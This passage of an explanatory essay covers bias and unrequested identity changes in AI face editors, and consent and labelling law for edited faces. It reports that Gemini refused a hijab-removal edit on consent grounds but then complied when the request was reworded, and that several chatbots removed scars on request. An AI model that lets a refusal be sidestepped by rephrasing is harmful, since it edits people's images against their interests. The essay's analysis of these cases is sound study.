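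*distance = ‖M − M′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)*

*M* and *M′* are the average lists before and after editing, and *C* and *C′* are tables of how much the numbers vary, separately and together. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. If each list had only one number, the distance would be the squared change in its average plus the squared change in its spread. If the average went from 1 to 3 and the spread from 1 to 1.5, the distance would be 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. A distance of 0 means that, for the group as a whole, the classifier's numbers have the same averages and variation before and after editing.

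The measure can miss changes to individuals. If an editor swapped the apparent ages of the younger and older halves of a group of men, the average and spread would stay the same. Hwang and colleagues calculated the distance separately for men and women, which at least stops changes of gender in opposite directions from cancelling out.

The table gives the average distance over 19 kinds of edit, such as adding blond hair to men, and the share of edited pictures in which another classifier recognised the requested attribute.

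| Editor | Distance | Requested attribute recognised, % |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 25.94 | 92.07 |
| FixedPointGAN | 24.50 | 91.01 |
| FairFaceGAN, two-part representation only | 13.91 | 90.55 |
| FairFaceGAN, protected-attribute loss only | 20.82 | 92.11 |
| FairFaceGAN, both | 4.35 | 89.71 |
| FairFaceGAN, both, plus a loss for picture quality | 7.24 | 90.66 |

The version with both methods had a distance of 4.35, about a sixth of StarGAN's, and the classifier recognised its edits 2.4 percentage points less often than StarGAN's. Hwang and colleagues' final version added a training loss that improved the pictures, and had a distance of 7.24 and a recognition rate 1.4 points below StarGAN's. The classifier recognised the attributes in only 88.88% of unedited photographs, less often than in any editor's pictures, so a slightly lower rate may partly reflect less exaggerated edits rather than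 worse ones.

Hwang and colleagues measured these distances with the same classifier that the second loss uses in training, so the low distances are weaker evidence than they seem. FairFaceGAN was trained to reduce differences that this classifier could detect, while StarGAN was not. The version with only the two-part representation was trained without the classifier, so it gives a fairer comparison. Its distance was 13.91, a little over half of StarGAN's. The two-part representation therefore appears to help, but it is harder to judge how much the second loss adds.

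More than half of StarGAN's total distance came from adding or removing blond hair. Making women blond produced the highest distance, 135.7, compared with 56.3 for men. The edit is unlikely to have made the women look more male. It may have lightened their skin or made them look younger, but a single number for gender, race and age cannot show which of these changed.

Hwang and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on the classifier. They showed 73 people 24 photographs, each with the three editors' results, and asked which result best preserved the protected attributes. People chose FairFaceGAN 54% of the time, FixedPointGAN 34% and StarGAN 11%. This supports the claim that FairFaceGAN does best of the three, though people could choose a result as the best without thinking it good. It also casts doubt on the distance measure, on which FixedPointGAN and StarGAN scored about equally.

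Another test added the edited faces to the training data for an attractiveness classifier. Trained on the original photographs alone, the classifier found 64% of the men labelled attractive and 86% of the women, a gap of 22 points. Adding FairFaceGAN's pictures cut the gap to 11 points, while adding StarGAN's widened it to 27. But the percentages imply that the test set had only 39 men labelled attractive, and that the classifier found 29 of them with FairFaceGAN's pictures instead of 25, a difference too small to show that the method makes classifiers fairer.

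### Skin tone and race in edits from written instructions

Users of current editors can write any instruction, so developers can't list every attribute an edit might involve. Seo and colleagues asked three recent editors to show people in new roles or situations, and tested what else changed. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. Each editor carried out 20 instructions on every portrait, which gave 5,040 edited pictures.

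Ten of the instructions named an occupation, such as chief executive, cleaner or fashion model. The others described a situation, such as using a wheelchair, receiving free food or sitting near a priority seat on public transport. Two AI models compared each edited picture with the original and scored the changes from 1 to 5.

They judged the skin to be lighter in 62–71% of the pictures, most often for Black and Indian sitters. But the share was 54% for East Asian sitters and 44% for White ones, which suggests that part of the lightening came from brighter lighting or general retouching. Some instructions may also have encouraged lightening. The one for a fashion model included the phrase "a polished and visually refined appearance", which could prompt the kind of retouching that FaceApp's "hot" filter applied. Very pale skin has little room to get lighter, which could explain some of the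 difference between groups.

Changes in apparent race are harder to attribute to lighting. The table gives the percentage of edited pictures that the AI judges scored 3 or more for change of race, meaning that some features that suggest race had changed.

| Sitters | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 8.8 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Latino | 14.2 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
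| Black | 6.7 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| East Asian | 5.4 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| White | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

White sitters had the lowest rate with every editor, but the most affected group varied by editor. Each group had only 12 people, so a few unusual portraits could change the order of the other groups. Step1X-Edit's rates may be lower partly because it ignored or barely carried out 21.6% of the instructions, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit.

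The AI judges may have been biased, because their instructions included each sitter's race, gender and age. Seo and colleagues therefore had 30 people rate a sample of the pictures, with three people rating each one. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin, the human averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22. The AI judges' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. People saw less than half as much lightening, but their ratings also differed significantly between racial groups. The racial disparity is therefore better established than the figure of 62–71%.

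Another test of gender stereotypes is weaker. Seo and colleagues used 50 sentences about occupations and reported that two editors moved people towards the stereotypical gender in 84% and 86% of cases. But about 40 of the sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, such as "he" for a lawyer or "she" for a nurse. An editor that followed the pronouns would score highly even if it had learned no stereotypes about occupations.

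### Describing the sitter in the instruction

Users can ask an editor to keep the features they care about. Seo and colleagues used an AI model to describe the sitters from their photographs, then added the descriptions to the editing instructions. One instruction was to keep the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions avoided words such as "Black" or "Indian" in case these triggered stereotypes.

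With FLUX.2-dev, the only editor for which the paper reports results by group, the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black sitters, 1.23 for Indian sitters and 0.56 for East Asian sitters. It fell by only 0.06 for White sitters, whose apparent race had hardly changed in the first place.

The sizes of these reductions are doubtful. A score of 1 means no change, and FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 without the descriptions, so the overall average could fall by at most 0.62. The reductions for the seven groups average 0.87, so they cannot all come from the balanced set of portraits that produced the 1.62 average, though they may come from a different selection of edits. The method probably does help, because the human ratings also showed less unintended change with the descriptions.

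The descriptions lowered the score for carrying out the instruction by 0.43 points on average. They also require extra work from the people whose faces the editor is most likely to change. A White user can type "show me as a doctor" and expect to keep her apparent race, while a Black user may have to add a paragraph about her skin, nose and hair. Seo and colleagues argue that editors should preserve these features by default.

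### Unrequested changes to hair, hats and pose

Nair and colleagues instead counted specific changes. They edited photographs of celebrities from CelebA and from CelebSET, a smaller collection with labels for skin tone. They applied four instructions in a row to each photograph, such as "Add round glasses" and then "Add a bucket hat". An AI model recorded the hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position after each step. If an edit meant to make the hair red also added stubble, they counted the stubble as an unrequested change.

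On average, the six models made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. One poor model raised this average, as the table of changes per 100 instructions shows.

| Model | CelebA | CelebSET |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext-Pro | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 21.6 | 27.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 64.0 | 68.4 |

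FLUX.1-dev's developers designed it mainly to generate new pictures, and its edits often looked like cartoons. Without FLUX.1-dev, the average would be about 17 per 100 instructions on CelebA and 21 on CelebSET.

Many of the changes fit the explanation based on training photographs. When asked for a bob cut, several models also straightened people's hair or turned it brown. They also tended to add a handlebar moustache to mutton-chop sideburns. Nair and colleagues suggest training on less predictable combinations, such as bob cuts with curly hair.

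The editors made more unrequested changes to photographs of men than of women in almost every comparison. When Nano Banana edited hair in the CelebA photographs, it made 18.0 unrequested changes per 100 instructions for men and 12.6 for women. Dark-skinned men usually had the most. SeedEdit made 33.3 per 100 when editing their hair, compared with 17.0 for light-skinned men, the next most affected group. Older people usually had more than younger ones, although CelebSET's older group had only eight celebrities aged 50 to 60.

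The choice of which features to count may explain part of the difference between men and women. Two of the eight recorded features were moustaches and beards, which give an editor more to alter on a man's face. Makeup was not recorded, so an editor could add lipstick to a woman's face without raising its count.

Recording errors may also have contributed to the high counts for dark-skinned men. The AI model agreed with human annotators on about 80% of features. A mistake cancels out if the model makes it both before and after an edit, but otherwise it looks like a change made by the editor. The model was especially unreliable about hair type. It agreed with people in only two of the 96 cases where they had judged the hair neither clearly straight nor clearly curly, as with a buzz cut. If more of the dark-skinned men had very short hair, the model could have recorded changes in hair type that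 never happened. This wouldn't explain why women had fewer changes in the CelebA photographs, or why the results were similar for so many editors.

Nair and colleagues measured likeness by using a face-recognition network to compare each edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most models, average similarity over the four edits was 22–33% lower than at the start. It fell further with each edit, so they advise against long sequences. Qwen-Edit preserved women's identities worse than men's in all four sets of CelebSET edits, even though it made more unrequested changes to men. Whether researchers count altered features or measure likeness can therefore change which group gets the worst results.

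### Comparing the two studies

Seo and colleagues and Nair and colleagues both found that recent editors often change more than the user requested, and that these extra changes tend to affect people with darker skin more. In both studies, an editor could follow instructions well and still change other parts of the face. Of the three editors Seo and colleagues tested, FLUX.2-dev followed instructions almost as well as the best one but changed apparent race the most. Nair and colleagues found few consistent differences between groups in how well editors followed instructions, but large differences in how many unrequested changes they made.

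The two studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Nair and colleagues did not record skin tone or race after each edit, so their count would have missed the lightening that Seo and colleagues found. Seo and colleagues did not count changes to hats or moustaches.

The instructions differed too. "Add round glasses" affects a small part of the picture, while showing someone as a surgeon calls for new clothes, a new setting and a new expression, and the editor may rely on stereotypes about who does the job. Celebrities' faces may also be easier to preserve, since the models could have learned from many photographs of them. Nair and colleagues favoured pictures that a face-recognition network could already match closely to the right person. Seo and colleagues used FairFace portraits, most of which probably show people whose faces the models had never learned.

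Neither study answers the question for ageing, gender and expression, the edits that made FaceApp famous. Nair and colleagues left out all three. One of Seo and colleagues' 20 instructions asked for the person as they might look in 30 years, but their main results combine it with the other 19. These figures therefore don't show how often a current editor changes a woman's apparent race when it makes her look 70.

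Both studies also tested models released by the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. But users have reported the problem since. In October 2026, Rhiannon Morgan reported that an AI edit of her workplace photograph had removed the signs of her skin condition.

### Preserving an attribute means measuring it

An editor can keep an attribute constant only if somebody can tell whether it has changed. The corrected age direction requires a gender classifier, FairFaceGAN requires a classifier for gender, race and age, and the written descriptions require an AI model that can describe a person's skin accurately. If any of these measurements is wrong, the editor will preserve the wrong thing. If developers refuse to classify race for ethical reasons, their editor may still preserve it, but they will find this harder to check.

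Each method also protects only the attributes it measures. A classifier for gender, race and age might not have flagged the edited photograph of Morgan, because all three could have stayed the same. Nair and colleagues found that Qwen-Edit often drew an actual toothbrush when someone asked for a "toothbrush mustache", but their count had no category for this error.

Measurements without racial categories could avoid some of these problems. Seo and colleagues suggest measuring skin colour directly and using face-recognition software to measure likeness. Measuring colour doesn't require anyone to decide a person's race, but brighter lighting can make skin appear lighter. Likeness scores can reveal changes that nobody thought to label, though not whether the nose, the skin or the person's age has changed.

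A user editing her own photograph often doesn't need any of this, because she knows what she looks like and can reject a bad result. A researcher who edits thousands of strangers' faces to test hiring software can't rely on that knowledge and needs to check a sample by eye.

Some requests don't require the editor to redraw the face. When Smith asked for a dog in her photograph, a program could have copied her face from the original, pixel by pixel, and drawn only the dog and its surroundings. Her face would have stayed the same without anyone classifying her age, gender or race. Copying the face doesn't work when a user wants to look 70, because the edit has to change the same skin, hair and features that reveal the user's gender and race.

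## Do consent and labelling settle the ethical questions?

Even an editor that made exactly the change its user wanted could do harm, because the user may be editing somebody else's face. A simple rule would let adults alter their own pictures as they like and rely on labels to protect everyone else. This works well for a woman who wants to see herself at 70, because she chose the edit, and if she posts the picture with a note that an app aged her, nobody should mistake it for a recent photograph. The rule works less well when one person edits another's face, or when a picture affects viewers who already know it is edited.

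### Edits that the person shown did not choose

On 22 January 2026, the US government announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong looking composed as an officer escorts her. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version in which she is weeping. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) quotes one of her lawyers, who was at the arrest and remembered her as "calm, rational, and dignified".

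NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the altered picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of editing. Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, replied to critics that "the memes will continue". Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) treats this reply as an indirect acknowledgement.

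Few people object when somebody adds a smile to their own selfie. This edit also changed only an expression, but it falsified a record of how a person behaved during an arrest. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that some people might interpret the picture as a sign of guilt. Ron Kuby, another lawyer, did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful penalty because of it.

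A label would have dealt with the deception but not the mockery. In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, says that people who are always online would instantly recognise the picture as a meme, while their grandparents might not. A label would help the grandparents, but the first group would learn nothing new from it, and Levy Armstrong would still be the target of the joke. She responded by releasing her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026), but most people whose faces are edited have no such recording.

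Stanford University's housing and dining department used AI to edit a photograph of students from a 2024 Lunar New Year dinner for a banner. Xu (2026), in *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy*, reports that the department put the students in Stanford clothing, slimmed two of their faces and replaced a third student, Billy Ramirez, who is Hispanic, with an image of a Black woman. Ramirez found this funny at first, but later said it made him feel "silenced and erased from a representation that was supposed to include me".

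Stanford had used the unaltered photograph in its publicity before, but agreeing to that use would not mean agreeing to a thinner face. Zachary Henderson, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026), thought the two students with altered faces should ask what they had consented to. He doubted that Ramirez had any legal recourse. If he is right, someone who is replaced completely may have a weaker legal claim than someone whose face is slimmed.

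A label on the banner would have warned prospective students not to treat it as evidence of who attends Stanford, but Ramirez would still have been missing from the picture. Stanford's policy forbids any use of AI to alter images of its people, and the university counted the alteration and the failure to disclose it as separate violations.

Some edits are wrong whether or not they are labelled. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has reported that offenders use tools that make people look younger to turn pictures of adults into child sexual abuse imagery.

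### "Make this person normal"

People sometimes edit a stranger's face because they think they are improving it. In tests reported in October 2026, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, with the instruction "make this person normal". According to Tech Times UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences in the first test. Claude and Meta AI refused, and their replies mentioned the importance of identity and representation. Gemini refused to edit a second photograph, while ChatGPT and Grok again complied. The tests were too few to estimate how often each tool would comply.

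The tools that complied left the person's hair and clothing unchanged, so the edits were successful if judged only by whether they made unrequested changes. The objection is to the request itself, which treats a scarred face as abnormal, so more precise editors would not resolve it.

Refusing every such request would also block legitimate uses. Somebody with a scar may want to see their own face without it, perhaps before deciding on surgery, much as some transgender people use gender filters before deciding on treatment. The tool usually cannot verify that the user is the person in the photograph. A developer could ask users to confirm that they are, but a dishonest user could say yes.

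The Guardian found that whether a chatbot refuses an edit over consent can depend on how the user phrases the request. It asked chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied. *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that Gemini first refused on the grounds that it could not alter a real person's appearance without their consent. When asked to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab.

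The woman in the test did not exist, so nobody's consent was missing, but the newspaper had a real case in mind. Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, had posted a picture of a Muslim woman crossing a street, edited to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress, with a French caption meaning "French liberty". It is unclear who made the edit or with what software. Claude's response to the Guardian was that it would refuse such a request, but also that it had no image-editing feature. Its refusal in the BBC Wales tests is therefore weaker evidence of a working safeguard than a refusal by a tool that can edit pictures.

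Katie Piper, a British television presenter who survived an acid attack in 2008, objected in July 2026 after people asked Grok to "make her look normal" (Wetherill, 2026, *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI*). Nikki Lilly, a British presenter with a condition that affects her face, posted a video to which strangers replied with AI pictures that removed her condition, telling her she was beautiful. In Marie Claire's *I Had To Grieve My Old Appearance*, she says they "genuinely seemed to think they were doing something positive". Knowing that the pictures were artificial did not make them less hurtful to her.

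Rhiannon Morgan's workplace photograph is a separate case, because nobody is known to have asked for a change to her appearance. She has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister. Somebody had reportedly used AI only to rearrange pictures for a staff newsletter, but the published version showed her with smoother skin and no redness or hard skin on her hands. She said AI could "eradicate the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through" in seconds. Canva, a design-software company, said it does not automatically retouch photographs and was investigating.

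If the change was an accident, the newsletter's editors did not know there was anything to label or to ask Morgan about. Showing her the finished page before publication would have been a better safeguard than a consent form or a label.

### What users agree to when they upload a face

People who choose to have their photograph edited may still object to what the company does with it. When FaceApp's ageing filter became hugely popular in July 2019, users noticed that by uploading a picture they had granted the company a perpetual, irrevocable and worldwide licence to use it. A rumour also spread that the app copied people's entire photo libraries, but security researchers found that it uploaded only the picture the user selected.

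Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, asked the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, partly because FaceApp's developers worked in Russia. FaceApp said that it deleted most pictures from its servers within 48 hours and did not transfer user data to Russia. The FBI later told Schumer that it considered any app developed in Russia a potential counterintelligence threat. This was a general policy, not a finding that FaceApp had misused anyone's picture. Prompt deletion was a reasonable answer to worries about storage, but it didn't explain why the company needed a permanent licence.

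Illinois requires a clearer form of consent. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company can collect a scan of someone's face geometry only after explaining in writing why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and obtaining a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation.

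The Act does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data. Suits against photo apps therefore depend on whether the software measures the face, as many filters must do to find the eyes and mouth. Snap, which owns Snapchat, agreed in 2022 to pay $35 million to settle a suit over its filters, though it denied that they collected data that could identify anyone. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that suggested names for people in users' photographs. In 2023, users brought similar claims over Lensa, an app that turns selfies into AI portraits, but the court sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether the app had broken the law.

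The Act can also protect people who never used the app. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly*, a man sued a photo-printing company for allegedly scanning his face in a picture that somebody else had uploaded. In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. This protection is important when users edit pictures of their friends, because a user who accepts the app's terms cannot consent for them. But it covers the scan, not the edited picture, so a company could obtain a valid release from everyone in a picture and still produce an edit that humiliates one of them.

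### Consent to blind methods

Blind methods usually need group labels for training, and these labels raise a separate consent question. The celebrities in CelebA, for example, had no say in how they were labelled. Someone might be happy to contribute a photograph to research but object to a stranger guessing their race from it.

Developers could get both consent and more accurate labels by asking people to describe themselves. But the people with the most reason to fear misuse of this information may be the most likely to refuse, which would leave developers with the least data about those they most need to protect. A classifier could guess the missing labels, but using it would override those people's refusal.

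European law deals with this conflict mainly through safeguards and does not always require consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, racial or ethnic origin is special-category data, which organisations may use only on limited grounds. Gender and age are not in that category, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use special-category data to detect and correct bias.

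The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other organisations, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems. The safeguards limit the risks of a developer holding race labels, but a person's data may still be used in a fairness test that they would have declined to join.

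Some blind methods also change the picture other people see. Quadrianto and colleagues' system, for example, coloured in men's lips. An applicant who expects discrimination might welcome such a filter. A transgender woman who has spent years making her appearance match her gender might hate it, and Ramirez's reaction to the Stanford banner suggests others would too. Telling the recruiter that software had altered the portrait would not address her objection.

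Letting applicants choose whether to use the filter would respect their wishes but could defeat its purpose. If mostly women chose it, a recruiter could treat a filtered portrait as a sign that the applicant was a woman. Applicants who need the job may also feel unable to refuse an employer's request. Leaving photographs out of applications avoids both problems.

### Labelling laws in China and Europe

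China's provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover both consent and labelling, and they list the editing of personal attributes alongside face generation and face swapping. A company whose tool edits faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person they are editing and obtain that person's separate consent. The prompt may remind an honest user to ask, but the company does not have to check that the user did so.

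The provisions also require a hidden marker in the output of such tools. If an edit significantly changes someone's identifying features and might mislead the public, the picture also needs a conspicuous label. Further measures, in force since September 2025, specify how companies must apply visible labels and embed hidden ones in a file's data.

The EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between the companies that make editing tools and the organisations that use them. Under Article 50, the maker of a tool that generates or manipulates images must mark its output so that software can detect the manipulation. Anyone who uses AI to make a *deepfake*, which the Act defines as a realistic picture, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic, must disclose this. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving the makers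 of tools already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the markers.

The duty to add markers does not apply to tools that assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the picture or its meaning. Correcting a photograph's brightness should qualify for this exception, but making a woman of 35 look 70 should not. Beauty filters and skin lightening are both harder to classify. A beauty filter that smooths the skin, for example, makes an edit that is routine in photography but can also remove the signs of a skin condition, as in Morgan's picture.

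The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A European government office that posted a picture realistically edited to show a prisoner weeping would normally have to disclose the edit, but a private person who did the same for amusement would not. Obviously satirical work needs only a less intrusive disclosure. None of these labelling duties requires the consent of the person pictured, though that person may still have a claim under privacy or defamation law.

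France and Norway have narrower rules, meant to protect viewers from unrealistic bodies. Since October 2017, a French decree has required the label "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial photographs in which a model's figure has been made thinner or heavier with software. The decree does not cover changes to the face, but a 2023 law on paid influencers also required labels for altered faces. Since July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertisements, including those by paid influencers, in which editing has changed a person's body size, body shape or skin. Neither country's rules cover an ordinary user's beautified selfie unless it advertises something.

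Websites can add their own rules. In December 2026, Meta announced that it would restrict recommendations of realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook if their creators had not disclosed how they made them. Puri (2026), in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*, reports that creators will be able to appeal if Meta wrongly identifies their work as AI-generated. The restriction gives people who want a large audience a reason to label their pictures. It does less to stop somebody from sending an edited picture of a classmate to a few friends, who don't need a recommendation to see it.

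Both hidden markers and automatic detection have to work reliably. The Intercept checked the White House picture with SynthID, a Google system that looks for markers left by the company's own AI tools. SynthID first indicated that Google's tools had altered the picture, but a later test classified it as authentic. Google could not explain the difference. Journalists could still show that the picture was false because Noem had posted the original.

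### Do labels reduce harm to viewers?

A label can correct a false belief about how someone looks without changing how the picture makes a viewer feel. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) quotes Mia Perumal, a student who has recovered from an eating disorder and is seeing more very thin AI-generated people in her social media feeds. She told the BBC that "eating disorders don't really listen to rationality".

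Psychologists began testing labels on retouched photographs well before the current editing tools existed, and an early result was encouraging. In *Reality Check*, Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues (2012) showed female students fashion photographs with or without a warning that the images had been digitally altered. Those who saw the warnings reported less body dissatisfaction than those who saw the same photographs without them.

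Research has given this benefit little support. In *Disclaimer Labels on Fashion Magazine Advertisements* (2013), Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues compared advertisements with no label, a general label and a specific label describing what had been altered. Overall, neither label reduced women's dissatisfaction with their bodies. Among women who often compared their appearance with other people's, the specific label increased dissatisfaction. In *Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (2020), Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers combined the results of many such experiments and found no good evidence that labels protect viewers.

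One explanation comes from an eye-tracking experiment, *Directing Gaze* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2014), which found that a label naming particular parts of the body led women to look more at those parts. A viewer who reads that a model's thighs were slimmed may look at them more closely and still compare them with her own.

Most of these experiments measured how young women felt soon after seeing photographs of thin models. They are weak evidence about men, older people or edits to faces, and they cannot show whether years of labels would make advertisers retouch less. Because they measured body image, they also do not count against labels meant to prevent deception, as in the White House case. The French and Norwegian labels disclose that a picture has been retouched but do not name the body part, so they at least avoid the wording that did worst in the 2013 experiment.
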